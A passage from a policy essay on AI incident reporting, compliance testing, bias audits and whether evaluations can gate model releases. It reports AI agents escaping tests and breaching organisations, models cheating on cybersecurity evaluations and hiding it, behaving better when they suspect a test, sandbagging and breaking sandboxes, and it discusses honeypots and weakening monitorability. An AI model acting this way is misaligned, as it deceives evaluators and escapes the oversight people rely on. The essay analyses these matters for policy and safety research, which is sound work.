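Arnold and Llerena show that American state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has to file a report only if these conditions hold, but regulators might need a full report to judge whether they do.

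The position in the EU is also uncertain. TNW notes that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the breach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself. But the official said the Act does apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may well contest that reading, and no court has ruled on it.

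### The EU's response

The Commission first learned of the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both told it before going public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

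To a sceptic, this looks like a penalty for honesty. Anthropic searched its own records, told the victims and the regulator, and now expects an investigation, while a competitor that never checked its records has nothing to explain. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies offering information voluntarily would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Politicians also reacted quickly, with Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) writing to Meta two days after the company confirmed its incident. The next company's lawyers may well advise against a review like Anthropic's.

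Another reading is that the law is working as intended. Real organisations suffered break-ins, and a regulator that ignored them because the companies had disclosed them would be failing the victims. Bloomberg's sources described the possible offence as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is separate from the decision to disclose. The Commission also questioned companies that had not come forward. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. Meta also disclosed an incident, but the planned proceedings reportedly concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, so disclosure alone does not explain who faces an investigation.

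The second reading fits the facts better so far, since the Commission has fined nobody. But a developer deciding whether to search its records will care about how an investigation might end. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, it must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. It doesn't have to consider whether the company reported its own breach, although national authorities must do so for most other breaches of the Act. The Commission may still be lenient towards a company that came forward, but the company can't count on it.

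### Protected reporting

American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish the people who file them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes are not protected. A separate programme lets airlines avoid a fine if they report a violation before the FAA discovers it and then fix the cause.

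Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for AI, with laws that let companies anonymise and combine their reports. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a handful of companies could have trained a particular kind of frontier model, while thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake. The airline programme is a better precedent because it relies on leniency and does not need to hide the company's name.

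Such leniency is a form of safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from a penalty if it meets stated conditions. A second invented example shows what it can achieve. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its records contain an undiscovered breach. A review would cost €1 million, and the fine for a breach is €50 million. If there is a breach and the developer doesn't review its records, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover it.

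| Rules | Expected cost of reviewing and reporting | Expected cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine for everyone | €1m + 10% × €50m = €6m | 10% × 20% × €50m = €1m |
| No fine for a company that reports its own breach | €1m | €1m |
| The same, with outsiders twice as likely to discover a breach | €1m | 10% × 40% × €50m = €2m |

With a full fine for everyone, the developer saves €5 million on average by not looking for breaches. The safe harbour removes that advantage, but the developer gains by looking only if hidden breaches become more likely to be discovered or the fine for hiding them rises. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside strict enforcement against companies that don't use it. It also needs limits, or it would excuse carelessness. The law could restrict it to unintentional breaches that the company reports promptly and repairs, and leave victims free to claim compensation.

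Whistleblowers can make hidden breaches more likely to come out. The EU's AI Office has launched a tool for reporting breaches, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing the gravest risks when those staff report a serious danger. But formal protection may not be enough. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

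A whistleblower could have revealed the wiki episode, since people at OpenAI knew about it for weeks, but nobody at Anthropic could have reported its incidents in April, because nobody there knew about them. For a law to bring breaches like those to light sooner, it would have to require developers to review the records of their riskiest tests at fixed intervals. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models, partly because these don't fall due just before a launch, when a company is most tempted to rush. For ongoing incidents, they suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem.

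## Does testing for compliance make the tests worse?

A law that makes developers run more tests can still leave them knowing less about their models. A team that wants to improve a chatbot looks for questions it gets wrong, because each one shows something to fix. If a wrong answer can lead to a fine, the team has a reason to look for questions the chatbot gets right instead.

In 1967, the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms "formative" for an evaluation people use to improve something they are still working on, and "summative" for one they use to judge the finished thing. A practice exam is formative and a final exam is summative, even if the questions are identical. A pupil who is confused about the material has good reason to reveal that in the practice exam but hide it in the final.

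Scriven was answering the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who had argued that evaluation does most good when it shows the designers of a school course what to revise. Scriven thought somebody also had to judge whether the course was worth having. Foreign-aid agencies later had a similar dispute, because donors wanted the same evaluations to account for their money and help aid workers learn. Sceptics expected staff to hide failures if they feared for their funding. In 2010 the evaluation specialist Irene Guijt argued that the incompatibility of accountability and learning was a myth, and that each requires the other. Much depends on what the donor punishes, because staff can safely report a failed project if they lose funding only for hiding a failure or repeating it.

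### How a target spoils a measure

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 80% of dangerous requests, both in a regulator's test and in ordinary use, and the regulator then demands 95% on the test. The developer could spend six months teaching the model to recognise danger, and raise both figures to 95%. Or it could spend a week training the model on requests worded like the test questions, which might raise the test score to 96% but refusals in ordinary use only to 82%. The score, previously accurate, would then overstate refusals in ordinary use by 14 percentage points. The same kind of gap will develop without any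 cheating if a team tries many changes and keeps whichever ones raise the score.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), written after auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's records and internal controls instead of the work itself. Some organisations respond by leaving the audit to a compliance office whose paperwork has little to do with everyone else's work. In others, staff organise their work around the audit and neglect whatever the auditors don't count. Power called audits rituals because they can reassure outsiders even when they reveal little. His account fits California's SB 53 better than it fits a hacking test, since the state mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own written framework.

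### New York's bias audits

Goodhart and Power give reasons to expect trouble, but no way to predict how much. The best evidence in AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

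The auditor compares how often the tool advances people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.5. But once the employer publishes that figure, a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use it in a case under other laws.

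Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ among others, such as restaurants and warehouses.

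One reason is the law's scope, which covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets that test. The law can require an audit from one company but not from another that uses the same software. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has nothing to report.

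The companies covered by the law helped narrow its scope. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

Some employers also seem to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves's team that many of the tools on the market, if not most, break that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for this is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find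 out why.

The city did little to stop this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for a consultancy that sells these audits, that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for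 finding violations that nobody had complained about.

Enforcement may now get stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

### Were the audits themselves any good?

A clearer definition and more inspectors could fix the problems of scope and enforcement without changing the test. But the test itself also had problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and documented these problems in *Auditing the Audits*.

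The law lets auditors use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company may post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring.

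Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example the tool also assessed 25 people of unknown sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125, or 0.32, and their impact ratio 0.64. If the tool advanced them instead, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of people with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes these people all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they resembled the other applicants, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

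More than half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unflattering results, even if others withheld theirs. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that nine in 386 ratios were below 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 30, each with a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will be.

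It is hard to tell from this evidence whether compliance made the audits worse, because nobody measured their quality before the law and there is no similar city without the law to compare. The random scores and pooled data look like the result of rules that were loose from the start, rather than of a good test getting worse under pressure. The withheld reports are better evidence that compliance makes tests worse, because those employers had paid to learn about their tools and apparently hid what they learned for fear of being sued. But they could still act on the results, so the threat of a lawsuit limited what the public could learn more than what the employers could.

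The auditors saw some clients learn from the audits. One told Groves and colleagues that clients went through something like the stages of grief, first insisting that they must have sent the wrong data and eventually accepting the result. Another had clients who shared little data until early results showed a problem, and then gave full access. The auditors disagreed about whether they should help clients fix what they found. Some thought that giving advice would compromise an auditor's independence, while another said that working closely with clients made the audits better. US law settles this for auditors of public companies' accounts by forbidding them to sell certain other services to the same client.

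Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some other employers stopped using the tools, even though the city had not enforced the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, which no law requires employers to publish.

A later Connecticut law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools but does not require bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). If somebody sues for discrimination, a court can consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test that New York's law does not, though ignoring a bad result could presumably still count against them.

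### Are voluntary tests any better?

Critics of compulsory testing need to compare it with what developers and researchers report voluntarily. *Evaluation Cards* helps with this comparison by analysing about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Most of these results were not legally required to be published. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. None of the records for tests of AI agents stated the limits on the agent's run.

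The researchers also looked at 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none. Such overlap is rare, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Of the 181 sets of results that several organisations had published on the same measure, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

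These figures measure documentation, and a badly documented test may still be a good one. Some of the missing details may also exist in sources the researchers did not collect. But the figures make it hard to argue that a legal duty would damage a practice that now works well. A regulator can also fix omissions more easily than bad tests, by telling developers which settings to report.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around late 2024, that voluntary tests for extreme risks also have political problems. Many evaluators share funders with the groups that campaign for compulsory evaluation, so opponents can portray the campaign as self-interested. For example, Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost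 support because of it.

Leicht also thinks evaluators are rewarded for the wrong results. A frightening new capability makes headlines, and it can also help the developer by advertising a powerful model. "AI can deceive its makers" is almost as good a headline if the model does so in 1% of tests as in 50%. Evaluators therefore have less reason to do the slower work of finding out how often a model misbehaves and under what conditions.

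Readers then interpret the results according to what they already believed. Leicht compares this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. If a model schemes after an evaluator tells it to pursue a goal at all costs, people who already worried about scheming see proof that it can happen, while people who didn't see a model doing what it was told. If a government wanted to set a threshold for scheming, the two groups would be unable to agree on whether the model had crossed it.

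Last, he argues that people get used to ignoring alarming results. If developers keep releasing models after worrying test results and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can cite each release as a reason to discount the next warning. On this view, a test can lose its value because it has too few consequences, the reverse of Goodhart's problem.

Leicht argues from observation, without data, and part of his essay is now out of date. He writes that no jurisdiction requires models to achieve particular test results before release, but China now sets pass marks for public services. Governments also reacted quickly to some results in 2026, as the British ministers did when they wrote to business leaders about Claude Mythos Preview. But several developers have weakened their pledges to pause at a danger threshold, which is the kind of drift Leicht feared.

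Leicht proposes that evaluators sell a technical service and leave the campaigning to others, and that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. Evaluators should also make clear whether a result is a warning about the model itself or about where the technology is heading. Outsiders could then check whether the warnings were right. But a recommendation is a summative judgement, and developers would have more reason to influence a test that ended in one.

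### Making tests harder to game

An obvious defence against Goodhart's law is to keep the test questions secret. Dave and colleagues explored this in a computer simulation in which six AI developers compete over 40 simulated months for 51 groups of customers. An evaluator publishes benchmark scores, and the media, funders and a regulator react to them. Each developer's model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each benchmark rewards a different mix of them. The developers never see the exact mix, but they learn from their scores where to invest. Language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

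The researchers compared each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of customers who cared about the abilities it tested. In the runs with language models, switching from public to private questions narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gap widened because the private questions weighted abilities slightly differently. Suppose a model rates 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. It would score 0.605 on a public medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. If the private questions weight the two equally, it would score 0.65 on them, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

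The simulation shows how secrecy could backfire, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and built in the difference between public and private questions. When they gave both kinds the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, so secrecy barely affected what the developers built. Dave and colleagues got similar results with other language models, but write that the simulation "predicts no real market". They have not yet simulated disclosure laws or checks on developers' safety commitments, so their result is more useful to benchmark designers than to lawmakers. An evaluator who keeps questions secret should at least check that they measure the same abilities as the public ones.

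A regulator can also publish the method but keep the questions secret. Learner drivers know that they will have to park and turn, and how the examiner will mark them, but not which streets they will drive on, so they can prepare only by learning to drive. Publishing the method also lets outside researchers criticise it. Replacing the questions regularly, as China's standard requires, limits the damage if some leak. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so evaluators need to repeat some old questions to keep the scores comparable.

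Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its rules. An AI regulator could test a chatbot through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer. This would not work for unreleased models or versions without safeguards, because only the developer can provide them. Some models can also detect a test even though their developer didn't design them to.

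Car safety ratings are good evidence that a public test with commercial consequences can improve a product. The US government began publishing crash test results in the late 1970s, and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added its own ratings in 1995. Buyers could compare cars, and manufacturers redesigned those that did badly. The institute has found that drivers of cars with its top rating in one frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating.

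Carmakers also designed for the test. In 2012 the IIHS began crashing the front corner of cars on the driver's side into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their cars. Four years later, the IIHS tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The IIHS then started rating the passenger's side, and carmakers improved that too.

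The IIHS could correct its tests because it could crash the same car in a new way and compare its ratings with deaths on real roads. AI evaluators can do something similar for frequent failures, for example by checking whether chatbots with high scores get fewer complaints about refunds. For extreme risks, evaluators have almost no record of real harm to compare with the scores. Developers could therefore learn to pass a test without making their models safer, and it might take years for anyone to notice.

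## Can tests for extreme risk decide whether a model is released?

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether a test should decide if a model is released. A release gate is a rule that forbids releasing a model if a test finds a dangerous ability and allows it if the test finds none. Such a rule makes sense only if both results are evidence of whether the model is safe to release.

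Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a power company's network. Their test detects this ability in 60% of the models that have it and has no false positives. If the model breaks into the test network, the experts know it has the ability. If it doesn't, the chance that it has the ability falls only to about 9% (0.2 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8)). A test that caught 95% of such models would lower the chance to about 1%. But evaluators don't know what share of capable models their test misses, because they have no set of models whose abilities are known.

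A positive result is more reliable, though it can also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online or probed the test software. A release decision that counted such successes could hold back a model for a skill it lacks. However, a model that gets around network restrictions to cheat has shown a different skill that evaluators should know about.

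### From a test score to a claim of safety

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones), try to get the model to do them, and take action if it succeeds. If the model never succeeds, the developer treats it as safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that this last step depends on assumptions developers may not have examined.

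Suppose a model fails all 40 tasks in a set of simulated break-ins, and its developer argues that releasing it could not lead to a large blackout. Every step of that argument needs a further assumption.

| Claim | Assumption behind it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do these 40 tasks | Elicitation: the evaluators brought out its full ability | Better tools or more attempts might bring success |
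| It cannot break into a real power company's network | Proxy tasks: any model that could do this would have solved at least one of the 40 | The real network may have a way in that the simulations lack |
| It cannot help anyone cause a large blackout | Threat model: the evaluators considered every route to a blackout | The model might write a message that tricks an engineer into revealing a password |
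| Releasing it could not lead to a large blackout | Stability: the model will stay as it was in the test | A customer might train it further or connect it to new tools |

The first assumption can fail badly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart cite a test that greatly underestimated what GPT-4 Turbo could do. The model exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

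Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot establish the upper limit of that ability. This may not matter much for misuse, because evaluators need only find the abilities an attacker could find. They can get ahead of attackers by testing a version without safeguards or training the model further, as long as attackers cannot steal or download the model and do the same. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a hostile state. Using tests to decide release is therefore most likely to work when the model stays on the developer's servers and the question is what an amateur could do with it.

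Risks from a model acting on its own are much harder to test for. Such a model could use abilities that no human has discovered, so evaluators would have to find the limit of what it can do. Further training can bring out a skill that the model is hiding, but only if humans can supply examples, which they can't do for an attack that no human has thought of. Evaluators also use honeypots, which are situations where a model could apparently misbehave without being seen. These can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test.

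Forecasts about later models are also unreliable. Developers look for "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model can probably write simple programs before it can write complicated ones with hidden back doors. If evaluators find no precursor, the developer assumes it can safely build a somewhat more capable model. But the dangerous ability could appear before the next round of tests, or at the same time as the precursor. If the risk is misuse, thorough tests of the finished model could still catch the ability before release. But tests before release may come too late if the model could escape its developer's control, because that danger begins with training and internal use.

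Barnett and Thiergart want the law to make developers publish their assumptions about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation, and justify them to outside experts. They also want development to stop if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. They argue that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous systems, so a regulator who applied the rule fully would have to halt frontier development whatever the tests found. Legislators who don't want that could still require developers to state and justify their assumptions, which would show a regulator where a developer's argument is weakest.

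### Risks outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in March 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone. A phishing email, for instance, may just tell someone about a deadline and ask them to click a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

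Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can misuse any model, so a release test based on whether misuse is possible would block every model. They would assess marginal risk instead, or how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. They would also use red-teaming as an early warning, so that people can strengthen defences outside the model, such as email filters. They want outsiders to lead red-teaming, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot fix must then admit to releasing the model anyway.

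A May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that testing models is useful, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. A release decision depends heavily on whether anything can stop the harm later. For example, an email filter can catch a phishing message. Someone trying to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, though a model might help with the skill.

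The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) also concludes that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe in real conditions. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society groups. The experts said that test results did not always change what companies did or released. The institute judged evaluations most workable at the time for gathering evidence for policy, less so for investigating a particular model or company, and least workable as a compulsory test before release.

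The institute still wanted regulators to have the power to block models that appear unsafe. It was confident that enough effort could overcome many of the problems, and it also wanted research into tests based on how a model works inside. Barnett and Thiergart call the main limits fundamental, but only for methods that judge a model by its observed behaviour. So neither the institute nor Barnett and Thiergart would trust release decisions based only on today's behavioural tests, though the institute is more hopeful about building better ones.

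### Do models help novices?

Uplift studies, in which novices attempt a task with or without a model's help, test a threat more directly than exam questions do. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of the differences was statistically significant.

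Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies suggest that models of that period helped novices more with knowledge than with laboratory work. But by the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a trial like Active Site's before each release.

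Developers therefore use quicker exercises, often with people who are not novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one in which biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz on a later system card, quotes the results of an exercise with Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings are based on people's guesses about working without the model, which are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. Mowshowitz agrees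 that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but asks what number would have crossed it. A developer using the exercise to decide whether to release a model would need to set that number beforehand.

A model's ability to help make known weapons no longer decides whether Anthropic releases it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released it to the public anyway, as Fable 5.1, with safeguards against such requests. The decision then depended on whether the safeguards would work, which is just as hard to prove. Anthropic had found no critical way round them, but that doesn't show that none exists.

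### Models that recognise tests

A test result is a poor guide to a release if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this suspicion about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Studies of more recent models have mostly found higher rates, although they measure different things:

- OpenAI studied six models and found that they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%.
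- In one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).
- Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures of 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

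This can distort a score. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects signs of a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it detects such signs in 80% of test runs but only 10% of real use, it will misbehave in 1% of test runs and 4.5% of real use.

Some evidence suggests that real models change their behaviour in this way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting, forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the first line of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task in a study that took a couple of days, so it doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

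Anthropic had earlier tried to suppress Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often the model recognised tests but gave little or no estimate of how this changed its behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate to correct the score. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the model's suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

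A model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work inside the company, but doesn't expect realism alone to solve the problem.

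If testing before release cannot settle how a model will behave, developers have more need to monitor it afterwards, often by using a second AI model to review its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AISI, December 2026) draws on UK AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It is therefore getting riskier to release a model on weak test evidence and rely on monitoring to catch what the tests missed.

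### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Supporters of testing can point to cases where test results changed a release, most notably that of Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely from 24 February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, which it had not done for any earlier model. In further tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because of these findings, Anthropic limited the April release to selected partners, who would use the model for cyber defence.

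Standard benchmarks gave little indication of the limits of the model's ability. According to hugobowne's *Overview* of the system card, the model solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A perfect score shows that a model can manage the hardest task, but not how much more it could do.

Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release. Outside testers, including government bodies, had contributed to its risk assessment, but the system card attributes the decision to the hacking findings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, although the model had become too capable for many of the company's most objective tests and the conclusion relied increasingly on judgement. The test results changed the release without triggering a rule set in advance,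 so another developer could have seen the same results and put the model on general sale.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* names GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, as the only precedent for initially withholding a new model from the public. OpenAI was cautious because it did not know what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic had specific findings about its model. Anthropic's case fits Barnett and Thiergart's view of what tests can do, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have relied on a test that found nothing.

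Anthropic has since used test results mainly to set the conditions of a release. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as it had Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards on the public version. Setting conditions is often more practical than only deciding whether to release a model, because it lets defenders use a dangerous skill that the public version blocks.

Fixed thresholds are also hard to apply when measurements are uncertain, as Anthropic's rule on automated research shows. The threshold is met when AI speeds up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. In November, Anthropic said it did not believe that internal use of Mythos 5.2 had doubled its pace of progress. Mowshowitz objects that the central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the true figure could well have been above 2. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a stock-market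 filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. With an estimate this uncertain, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof, because a developer could not show that it was below the threshold and a regulator could not show that it was above.

### Gates, warnings and safety cases

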